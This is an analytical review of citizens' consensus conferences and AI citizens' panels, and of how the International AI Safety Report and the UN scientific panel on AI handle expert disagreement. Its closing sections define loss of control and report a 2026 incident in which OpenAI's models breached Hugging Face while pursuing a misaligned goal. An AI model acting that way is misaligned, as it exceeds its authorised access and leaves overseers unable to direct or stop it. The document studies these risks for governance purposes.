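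Blok calls such events "expert dissent conferences", a phrase he takes from John O'Neill of Manchester University. He thinks their main benefit is that experts have to reveal their assumptions and disagreements in front of people who do not share them. The 2003 conference is an example. The economists had assured the panel that they agreed on the essentials, and a statement written by economists might well have repeated this. The consensus the citizens reached included the conclusion that the economists disagreed.

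Some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' document. Blok takes this as a sign of her credibility, and thinks the economists did badly because they would not reflect on their own values. A less flattering explanation is that the citizens followed the best performer, as Solomon feared medical panels might. Blok could not observe the citizens' private discussions, so his evidence fits both explanations. The Board's project coordinator said the citizens lost respect for the economists because the economists ignored their concerns, while some economists complained afterwards that the citizens "would not listen".

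### Effects in Denmark

Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the citizens' document on environmental economics. The coordinator called this lack of interest unusual, and earlier conferences had more influence. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length, and commissioned an opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, summarises Joss's findings that the conferences had influenced debates within the parties and in parliament, and that a 1989 conference on human genome research had led to legislation.

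Jorgensen also says that a conference on water pollution, requested by the prime minister, immediately affected a decision in parliament. But Hendriks points out that other Danish conferences had little or no direct effect on policy, and that parliament was never obliged to consider what the citizens wrote. Even a law that matches the citizens' advice is weak evidence of their influence if parties, expert committees and campaigners were recommending the same thing.

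Joss concluded that citizens' conferences should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them, and that they work better in a country with a strong and articulate civil society. The Board also benefited from regular contact with members of parliament and their committees, so they knew where a document came from and had sometimes asked for it.

Despite that connection, all the parties in parliament agreed on 15 November 2011 to add 300 million kroner to a research fund, partly by ending the Board's grant. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to repeal the law behind the Board, puts the saving at about 10 million kroner a year. In his notes to the bill, the research minister mentioned consensus conferences among the Board's methods without criticising them, and described the closure as a way to shift money to research.

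Three days after the agreement, EPTA (2011), the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, protested in an open letter to the members of parliament, describing the Board as a leader in its field. In June 2012 the Board re-emerged as a non-profit foundation that has to find paying clients for its projects. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* says that members of parliament appreciated the Board's work, but that ten years of growing hostility between left and right had reduced their demand for independent assessments. EPTA is hardly impartial about one of its own members, but it also reports a decline in requests for parliamentary hearings, which supports this explanation. No party made the Board's survival a condition of the agreement.

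### Boston, 1997

By 2005 organisers had held at least 50 such conferences in 16 countries. The first in the United States, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", took place at Tufts University, near Boston, in April 1997. Universities, foundations and the Loka Institute, a group that campaigns for public involvement in science, ran it on about $64,000.

The Boston organisers recruited nine of the 15 panelists by having students call roughly 1,000 random telephone numbers. They found the other six through posters and community groups, to add variety in race, age, education and experience with computers. Sixteen experts spoke, six of whom also sat on the 12-member steering committee. At Danish conferences, the citizens questioned the assembled experts on the second day. The Boston organisers had planned to do the same, but they could not afford to pay the experts to stay, and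 many left after their own talks.

Without a joint session, the panel could not ask one expert to respond to another. This may have affected its advice on schools. One member of the steering committee said he had learned from the talks that there was no evidence that computers improved learning, and was disappointed that the panel still wanted every school wired. Guston considers whether the panel had other reasons for wanting computers in schools, whether it judged the evidence differently, or whether, as one participant suspected, the organisers had picked speakers who favoured computers. Cross-examination would have helped to show which explanation was right.

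Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including 14 of the 15 panelists. None of them could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had changed. The federal government had not asked for advice, Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, and the panel had decided not to address the issues then before regulators. Its statement was too general to help anyone who had to make a decision.

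The panelists benefited more. Nine of the 14 said they had learned about telecommunications, 12 said they understood the country's technological issues better, and all 14 said they would take part again. But five were unhappy with the final report, and one remembered "rushing in the end". Only four felt better able to influence public policy. Guston counts the panel as a successful demonstration, since the organisers had mainly wanted to test whether Americans could hold one at all. He adds that repeating it without a serious attempt to influence policy would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

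### France, 1998

The French government itself called for the country's first citizens' conference, as Marris and Joly (1999) describe in *Between Consensus and Citizens*. In November 1997, ministers allowed farmers to grow a genetically modified maize and, in the same announcement, promised a public debate on genetically modified crops. Environmental groups complained that the government was consulting them about a decision it had already made.

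Parliament's technology assessment office organised the conference in six months, half the time the Danes usually allowed. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, was already conducting his own inquiry. The office drew the themes for the preparatory weekends from his private hearings with experts, and planned to draw the panel's list of experts from the same hearings. Its steering committee consisted entirely of researchers. The office feared that pressure groups would infiltrate the panel, so it hired a marketing agency to recruit members instead of advertising for volunteers as the Danes had done. Several environmental groups refused to take part.

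The organisers feared manipulation by opponents of the technology, and the environmental groups feared manipulation by its supporters. Both underestimated the citizens, who interrupted their teachers and the experts to bring them back to the panel's questions. After hearing 27 experts, the citizens spent 20 hours drafting their report. They accepted genetically modified crops on several conditions, including clear labelling, public representation in the regulatory system, laws on liability for future harm, and more public research on ecological risks. They also wanted an end to the use of antibiotic-resistance genes as markers in modified plants.

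Five weeks later the government announced its policy, which was much the same as before the conference. It approved two more types of maize, suspended approvals for plants such as oilseed rape that could cross with wild relatives, and promised stricter labelling. The panel had asked for a ban on antibiotic resistance genes, but the government chose to decide case by case. It never replied to the report point by point.

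Civil servants told Marris and Joly that the citizens had supported the government's position. The two researchers largely agree, and think the conference gave legitimacy to new policies that some people inside the government had opposed, and that ministers then pursued labelling more firmly. This is a real effect, but the easiest kind for a panel to have. The question of antibiotic resistance genes was a better test of influence, because the panel wanted something the government did not, and the government did not change its position.

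Marris and Joly noticed a similar timing problem elsewhere. Ten of the 19 conferences they counted outside Denmark were about genetic modification in food or farming, and most of those took place after companies had begun selling the products. Governments seemed to be using the format to get out of a controversy, whereas the Danish Board had intended it for technologies whose development was still open.

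### Six cities and a chat room

In 2003 the US Congress called for public input into nanotechnology research and named citizens' panels and consensus conferences as possible methods. The National Science Foundation then funded a much larger event in March 2008. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, studied the event from the participants' perspective. Delborne had helped run the group in Madison, Wisconsin, while the other two had only observed.

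The subject was human enhancement, the use of new technologies to improve people's bodies and minds. Eighty-six citizens in six cities took part, and the 74 who completed the programme received $500 each. Every group met in person for four full days over two weekends. Between the weekends, all the groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they questioned five experts. Each group then wrote its own report. Using six groups improved on earlier conferences because readers can compare the groups' conclusions and see which depend on who was in the group.

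The online sessions worked badly. Only some participants could type in the chat at any one time, so most people spent most of the sessions watching. The majority were highly critical of the chaos and felt that the experts had not dealt with some of their main questions. Public questioning is the stage at which a lay panel can find out where experts disagree, and the organisers had moved it online, where it was poorly suited.

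Most participants liked the experience overall and did not think that anyone had dominated the discussions, though Powell and colleagues also found underlying tensions. Few expected any political result. Most reasonably regarded the event as a research project, since a university centre had organised it with a research grant.

### Do voters follow a panel?

A panel could matter even if politicians ignored it, provided other citizens took its advice. Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021) tested this in *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, which reports five online experiments with 1,359 Americans. They described to participants a conference in which a representative group of citizens read balanced material, talked to competing experts for three days, and answered the same poll before and after. They then told participants how opinion at the conference had changed, but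 not which arguments had changed it.

In the first experiment, 99 people rated four policies from 1 to 7, read the results, and rated the policies again:

| Policy | Support at the conference, before and after | Support among readers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A government savings account for every newborn | 43% → 13% | 70% → 47% |
| Keeping foreign aid at its current level | 20% → 53% | 51% → 54% |
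| A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 54% → 39% | 65% → 56% |
| Making undocumented immigrants go home before they apply for residence | 45% → 25% | 37% → 29% |

The readers moved in the same direction as the conference on all four policies, although the change on foreign aid was small enough to be due to chance. The percentages slightly overstate readers' support, because the researchers counted everyone above 3.5 as a supporter, including people who chose 4, the middle of the scale. Participants who rate the same policy twice within minutes may also guess what the researchers hope to see. Three of the later experiments avoided this by comparing separate groups. Across all five studies, opinion shifted on several of the policies, but not all.

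The conference in these experiments differed from a Danish one in ways that probably made it more persuasive. Sloman and colleagues told readers that the participants fully represented the country's voters, a claim nobody could make about a Danish panel of 14 people. They also reported percentages, whereas a Danish panel would have published a document with many conditions. Readers saw no reasons, so although they may have found the panel credible, they could only follow or ignore its advice, not contest it.

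Mar and Gastil (2021) ran survey experiments on citizens' panels in three American states and found that most respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Telling them how the panels worked did not increase their trust. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less once they knew it had heard balanced testimony. The panels' findings still improved voters' knowledge and influenced some of their choices more than the usual official pamphlet did, and these effects hardly depended on whether voters trusted the panel. Perhaps the information was useful to people who cared little about where it came from.

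*Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports similar experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, which found that most citizens were very reluctant to let such panels make decisions. They wanted safeguards such as a large panel or a large majority behind each recommendation, and they preferred panels that advise elected politicians. A Danish panel would meet the preference for an advisory role but not the wish for a large panel.

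### Small panels, framing and pressure to agree

A panel of 14 is too small to reflect a population. If organisers picked 14 people at random, a view held by one person in ten would be missing from the panel 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴), and a view held by one in 20 would be missing almost half the time. Selecting for age, sex and region does not necessarily make the panel's opinions more representative. Volunteers also differ from other people, and the Boston organisers admitted that theirs were probably unusually civic-minded.

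Hendriks replies that organisers aim for a diverse panel and do not claim that it is statistically representative. Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, suggests that a lay panel extends the group who review scientific work, normally other scientists, to people whom a decision will affect. Size matters less for this purpose, because fourteen people can find a weak point in an argument as well as 1,400 can. But so small a panel cannot show how many other citizens share its values, so this argument justifies the panel's questions better than its recommendations.

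Organisers who want more participants can use planning cells, a German format in which many groups of about 25 citizens consider the same problem. In 2001 and 2002, for example, 425 Bavarians in 18 groups advised their state government on consumer protection. But the organisers choose the topics and speakers in advance and combine the groups' results themselves, so citizens lack the control over questions and text that the Danish format gives them.

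Critics also argue that whoever frames the issue largely determines the answer. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the French conference with a Swiss one on electricity held a month earlier, and finds that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on its initial framing. Even the Danish Board influenced its panel on environmental economics, by assuming that environmental economics would become more important and asking about its strengths and weaknesses, which made outright rejection look unrealistic. Blok does not call this bias, but thinks it helps explain why the citizens answered "yes, but".

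Letting citizens write their own questions is a safeguard, but the Boston panel used that freedom to avoid every issue that regulators were about to decide, and officials found its statement useless. It might be better for a parliament to name the decision it faces and let the panel add any questions it thinks the decision raises.

The third criticism is that the search for a single text pressures citizens to agree. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a review of the format's strengths and limits, describes the ideal as a shared understanding reached through discussion, without bargaining or a majority vote. It also lists how a panel decides that it has finished as one of the criteria for judging a conference. At many conferences, panels have finished partly because the press was coming in the morning. Tired people can mistake giving in for being convinced, and because panels deliberate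 in private, outsiders cannot tell the difference. Blok thinks consensus may be too ambitious for the most intractable disputes, and would settle for a clear display of where the experts differ.

A panel can still report a split under this format. The French citizens wrote that until their conditions were met, "part of the panel believes that a moratorium would be advisable". They did not say how many members held this view or why the others disagreed, which a full minority report would have included. Campaigners against genetically modified crops later quoted the call for a moratorium, often without the conditions.

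## Citizens' panels on AI

Danish conferences each had about 14 volunteers. Organisers of recent citizens' panels on AI have chosen larger groups by lot, and some have surveyed members before and after. The two panels with the fullest published reports, one Belgian and one Swiss, dealt mostly with jobs, fake images and regulation, and said little about severe risks.

### Belgium, 2024

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI to provide ideas for the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, and hired three companies to run the panel.

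The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes how the organisers recruited a citizens' panel on AI. They posted 16,200 letters to randomly chosen addresses, half of them to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. About 7% of the recipients, 1,170 people, signed up. The organisers drew 60 of them, balancing the group by region, language, age, sex and social background, and paid each member €320. The panel met for three weekends between February and April, and only three people dropped out.

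The organisers asked the citizens how they saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a broad "vision" because detailed advice might soon be out of date. Petit and Oleart, who observed all three weekends, object in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that these questions took the development of AI for granted.

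The citizens started without a definition of AI. The organisers thought a formal presentation would impose a framework on the discussion, so they began with demonstrations of 15 applications and asked the citizens what they thought and felt. The next morning experts answered the citizens' questions about what AI is, and that afternoon the citizens chose their themes. They heard a general introduction to AI only a month later, along with a presentation on the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. The organisers left out how the technology works because they saw the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological".

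This gave the citizens real control over the agenda, but it also let them treat almost anything digital as AI. The only figure in their message on AI's environmental impact was for an online video with 14 billion views, which they said had used as much energy as all the households of Ghent use in a year, though people can watch a video without using any AI. One member objected that the link to AI was tenuous, and asked why the panel wanted to punish AI for its energy use but not other programs. Petit and Oleart saw something similar at a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023, where a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse on the last weekend.

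### What the Belgian citizens recommended

The citizens agreed on nine messages, covering work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human involvement in decisions. None is about AI systems escaping human control. When the citizens warned of "losing control", they meant that Europe might lose its say over which AI products companies develop.

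The participants were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings, as low risk. They wanted lawmakers to classify them as high risk, because deepfakes can ruin reputations, influence elections and make people distrust even reliable information.

The citizens also widened the principle of a "human in the loop", under which a person oversees an automated decision. They wanted people to be able to explain and intervene throughout, not just have the last word. They thought a human should make the final decision in medicine, but they could accept a machine's decision in war as long as people controlled the data it used and took responsibility for the result.

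Members voted on each message separately. The organisers published the reasons of those who abstained or voted against, but not the vote counts. One man agreed with the message about the human in the loop but abstained because he had hardly been able to take part in the debate, a reservation that the Danish format would probably have hidden.

The organisers gave the panel the same questionnaire at the start and the end. The figures are average scores from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest):

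| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| The development of AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The organisers concluded that panels transform their members, but they had no control group. Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers changed the mix of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they considered too negative a view of AI. The rise in trust may therefore be due as much to the choice of speakers as to deliberation. The employment score is also hard to reconcile with the citizens' own text, which warns of rising unemployment and less money for social security.

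### Was it "citizenwashing"?

Petit and Oleart use this word for consultations that lend democratic legitimacy to policies already shaped by powerful interests. They counted more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, and found no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. They also saw a moderator interrupt a participant who asked why a discussion of AI in warfare kept returning to Ukraine but left out Israel.

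Their evidence is stronger about the process than about the result. They write that the citizens' economic ideas were mainly to encourage private investment, keep taxes low and form partnerships with business. The citizens did want more investment, but they also proposed taxing the profits from AI, looking into a universal basic income and fining suppliers whose products failed an environmental assessment, and they called monopolies a danger to democracy. If the organisers were steering the panel towards the wishes of large technology companies, they only partly succeeded.

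The panel's influence is harder to defend. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend, so the objection about deepfakes came too late to change it. According to Press Club Brussels, the project's closing announcement acknowledged "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act. Officials, companies and civil society groups responded at a public event in May. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". Her statement repeated one of the citizens' own slogans and committed her to nothing. A ministry official had promised to pass the citizens' work on to politicians, but Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never designed it to serve a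 concrete policy.

### French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, commissioned a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a draw in two stages. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses with a short survey, which 734 people completed. Of these, 177 were willing and free to attend, and a weighted draw selected 40 of them. They met for four days over two weekends.

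The organisers asked the citizens to discuss their concerns and expectations and to write proposals for politicians and society, rather than to answer a narrow question. Unlike the Belgians, the Swiss citizens heard an introduction to AI on the first day. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL centre covered the history of AI, how it works, and the data and energy it needs. He spoke again the next day, along with Olga Baranova of the association CH++. Two members of parliament discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. The citizens therefore shared some basic knowledge, but they did not define AI or risk in their proposals.

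Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for works made by humans and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for stable funding for AI research and named EPFL, which had commissioned the assembly and supplied its main speaker, as an example of a recipient. This doesn't show that EPFL steered anyone, and participants rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people rarely notice the influence of a speaker they trust, and an outside body could have chosen the speakers instead.

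In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. The citizens raised this concern in their preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously. None of the proposals sets such a limit or indicates which decisions it should cover. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* nevertheless presents "meaningful human control" as one of the main themes.

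*World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies. In Switzerland the fear did come up, but the organisers' survey, which every member had completed, had already listed it as a possible concern. The citizens did not turn it into a proposal. One likely reason is that they heard much more about regulation and data security than about how people might lose control of an AI system. They also had to reduce eight groups of issues to five.

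At the end, 39 participants filled in a questionnaire, and on average they reported a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view of AI. As in Belgium, this may be because familiarity reduces fear, or because many of the speakers worked on AI or promoted it. Neither panel heard the two sides of the dispute about catastrophic risk argue their case, so we can't tell from the results how such a hearing would affect opinion.

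No public authority had asked for the Swiss proposals or undertaken to answer them. EPFL calls them a working basis for further discussion.

### Narrower questions in the United States

American organisers have tried more specific questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event with 202 participants from across the country and another 52 from Colorado. It was a deliberative poll, in which people study briefing materials, talk in small groups and answer a survey, but don't write a joint text. They discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring, healthcare and housing. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was outside its scope. Because the participants used the legislators' definition, everyone knew which systems they were discussing.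 Unlike the Belgian and Swiss organisers, the lab could separate the effects of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway, because it also surveyed control groups of 273 and 67 people.

Another forum run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), came closer to the question of human control. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but they were open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. People can make this judgment about acceptable risk without a forecast, but it assumes that the agent will respect the approval step, which people who worry about loss of control doubt.

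A panel can also advise a body that has the power to act on its recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that in spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked 29 randomly selected residents how its administration should use AI. They worked on their recommendations for about 40 hours. The county can adopt rules for its own offices without anyone else's permission.

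AI companies are in a similar position, since they can change their own products. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, recalls that in 2023 Anthropic collected principles for its models from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. That model gave less biased answers than the standard version in some areas. This was a more direct response than the Belgian panel got, but it did not become regular practice. In January 2026 Anthropic published new principles written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

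### Who should judge a severe risk?

One objection to lay panels on AI risk is that ordinary people cannot judge technical forecasts. Experts disagree about whether future systems will resist being switched off, and 60 citizens are unlikely to settle the matter in six days. The Belgian panel's text partly supports this objection. The citizens wrote that AI is "less error-prone" than humans in medicine, and that an unemotional AI might sometimes choose to stay out of a war. Both claims are technical, the second is very speculative, and the citizens gave no evidence for either.

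In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) accepts much of the objection. Xiyue argues that citizens should not diagnose a technical failure, because this takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are well suited, however, to deciding what a society values and how much risk it should bear for those values. An assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and check afterwards whether the officials respected them.

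Both European panels made judgments of this kind. The Belgians thought environmental harm acceptable for AI that saves lives but not for useless applications. The Swiss wanted companies to bear part of the cost of the jobs their products destroy. The Belgians admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view of AI's effects on the economy, and proposed a separate panel on the subject. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes another group of citizens, in Brussels, who discussed an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages. Such a system requires a judgment about who should lose power, which engineers cannot make just by calculating the shortfall.

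People cannot decide whether to accept a risk without some idea of its size. Someone might accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in return for better medicines but refuse a one-in-ten chance. If experts can't agree which is closer to the truth, citizens who pick a number are forecasting. They could instead say how high a risk they would accept, and for which benefits, and leave experts to argue about whether a given system exceeds it. Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss organisers asked citizens to do this.

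Such a limit would be useful because AI companies largely set their own. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, point out that outside evaluators who apply a company's own risk thresholds cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help slow the AI race. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign also aims to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

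A global assembly could do harm if it met before its members understood the most serious risks. *World Citizen Assembly about AI* describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have made air pollution its priority and called climate change a long-term problem. People who remembered that verdict might have been slower to act once the evidence changed.

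## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Citizens and governments can't decide how much risk from AI to accept without knowing how large it might be. Two standing groups of experts now assess the evidence for them. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The other, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first report in July 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second. Both work from published research instead of hearing witnesses in public.

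### One chair and many reviewers

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the British government commissioned the report and hosts its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, share the secretariat's work.

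According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Bengio oversees the report from start to finish and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people write the text, and under his leadership they have full discretion over its contents. They make no specific policy recommendations.

Governments can comment on the report but do not decide its content. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only". Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The panel includes a nominee from China but none from the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies. Unlike the IPCC's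 summary, the report does not need line-by-line approval from governments.

The review has three steps:

1. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
2. A combined draft goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society.
3. The writers and the chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

Reviewers of the 2026 edition included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the report assesses. They can correct mistakes about those products that nobody else would notice, but they can also argue for gentler wording. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, while this report only names the reviewers, so readers cannot tell which the companies' staff did.

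The contributors publicly disagree with each other. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to develop much as earlier technologies did. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual contributor. So although Bengio is responsible for the text as chair, nobody is on record as agreeing with all of it. The report is closer to a thoroughly reviewed survey of the literature than to a consensus statement.

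### How the writers mark gaps and disagreements

The International AI Safety Report describes what evidence is missing for each risk. On loss of control, it concludes that "there is still insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would grow into such a danger. The report adds that researchers have not worked out in detail how a loss of control would unfold, and that nobody knows how capable a model must be before developers should have to take precautions. Even with an agreed threshold, several abilities might combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model had crossed it.

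On jobs, the International AI Safety Report states, "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts." Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones. Others argue that AI could lower both wages and employment if it does nearly everything better than people. The report attributes much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually perform almost all tasks more cheaply than humans and whether new kinds of work will appear.

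This is more useful than an average of the economists' forecasts, because the reader learns what to watch. It also shows that the disagreement is largely factual. National studies in Denmark and the United States had found no overall effect on employment, while other studies had found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Both camps could accept all of these findings, because the dispute was about systems that did not yet exist.

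Numbered references let the reader find the economists on each side. An asterisk marks many of the references that come from AI companies, including documentation of their own models, so a sceptic can quickly see where the report relies on a developer's account of its own product.

### Forty members and few published rules

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the panel's *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them. Their term is three years from 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

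The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists members from all five UN regions, with backgrounds in universities, companies, civil society and government. The UN chose them for their expertise and did not require them to have stayed out of the debate, so the panel is not neutral in the NIH sense. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her journalism.

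Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's members at their first meeting that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would support their independence.

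The published rules mostly concern outside instructions. Members serve in a personal capacity, and as UN "experts on mission" each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But a scientist who takes no instructions can still own shares in an AI company or depend on a donor who does.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes the panel's lack of detailed rules to the vague wording of the resolution. Governments could not agree on a full set of principles, so they adopted a text that did not settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and the UN-backed biodiversity platform, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports. A plenary would have given the AI panel clearer rules, but also given governments more control over it.

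The panel had to work quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. In between, it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It may not assess military uses of AI, and like the International AI Safety Report, it does not recommend policies. Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" it, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

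The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes recording where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) describes the contents as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The second phrase means that members could lend their names to the report without accepting all of it. Critics have sometimes misread it as meaning that every member objected to something. The panel then calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". It doesn't say how many members disagreed, or with what.

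### What the reports mean by their main terms

The reports differ in how much they define:

| | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General-purpose AI: models and systems that can perform many kinds of task | Machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", especially general-purpose ones |
| Scope | "Emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities | Some of the most pressing opportunities and risks outside military use |
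| Misalignment | A tendency to act against the intentions of developers, users, certain communities or society, depending on the context | AI behaviour that diverges from human goals and values |
| Systemic risk | A risk that results from the wide use of highly capable AI across society and the economy | No definition, although the panel calls flattery by chatbots a systemic risk |
| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No definition |

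Bengio and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger that general-purpose models will cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, but would fall under malicious use in the safety report.

Their definition of misalignment is also more careful than the panel's, because it allows for conflicts between people's intentions. If a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking for as long as possible and a user wants to stop, the chatbot can follow the company's intentions or the user's, but not both. The panel wrote "human goals and values" without specifying whose goals count.

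In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio criticizes the panel's definition of AI. He argues that by focusing on what a system can do, the panel draws attention away from the question of who built it to do so. That seems a fair criticism of the definition, which doesn't mention people, but it is less fair to the report as a whole. The panel writes, for example, that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and blames much of the harm on decisions about how companies design and deploy their systems.

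A bigger problem is that the panel does not define loss of control. It warns that this risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, but a reader cannot tell whether loss of control means a program that ignores an instruction for an hour or one that humanity can never switch off. Ada and Ben, the invented experts who meant different things by "catastrophe", could both have agreed with this warning.

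In September, the panel supplied a definition of loss of control in a brief on that summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The term meant that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the findings. Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

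Seven months earlier, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, had stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The apparent reversal came partly from new evidence, since the February report used research published before December 2025 and the incident happened in mid-2026. It also came partly from a change in definition, because the September wording drops the condition that there is no clear way to regain control and so can cover an episode that people managed to stop. Even though the two documents come from groups under the same chair, comparing them doesn't show how far the risk has grown unless the reader adjusts for this change.

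The brief is otherwise careful. The panel separates what happened in the incident from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### Did the panel smooth over its disagreements?

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel was mandated to document disagreement but presented a "smoothed broad consensus". In their view, forty experts from different regions and disciplines were bound to disagree, and the disputes should have been the most valuable part of the report. They want the panel to publish what counts as consensus,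 how it handles minority positions, and the basis for each competing view.

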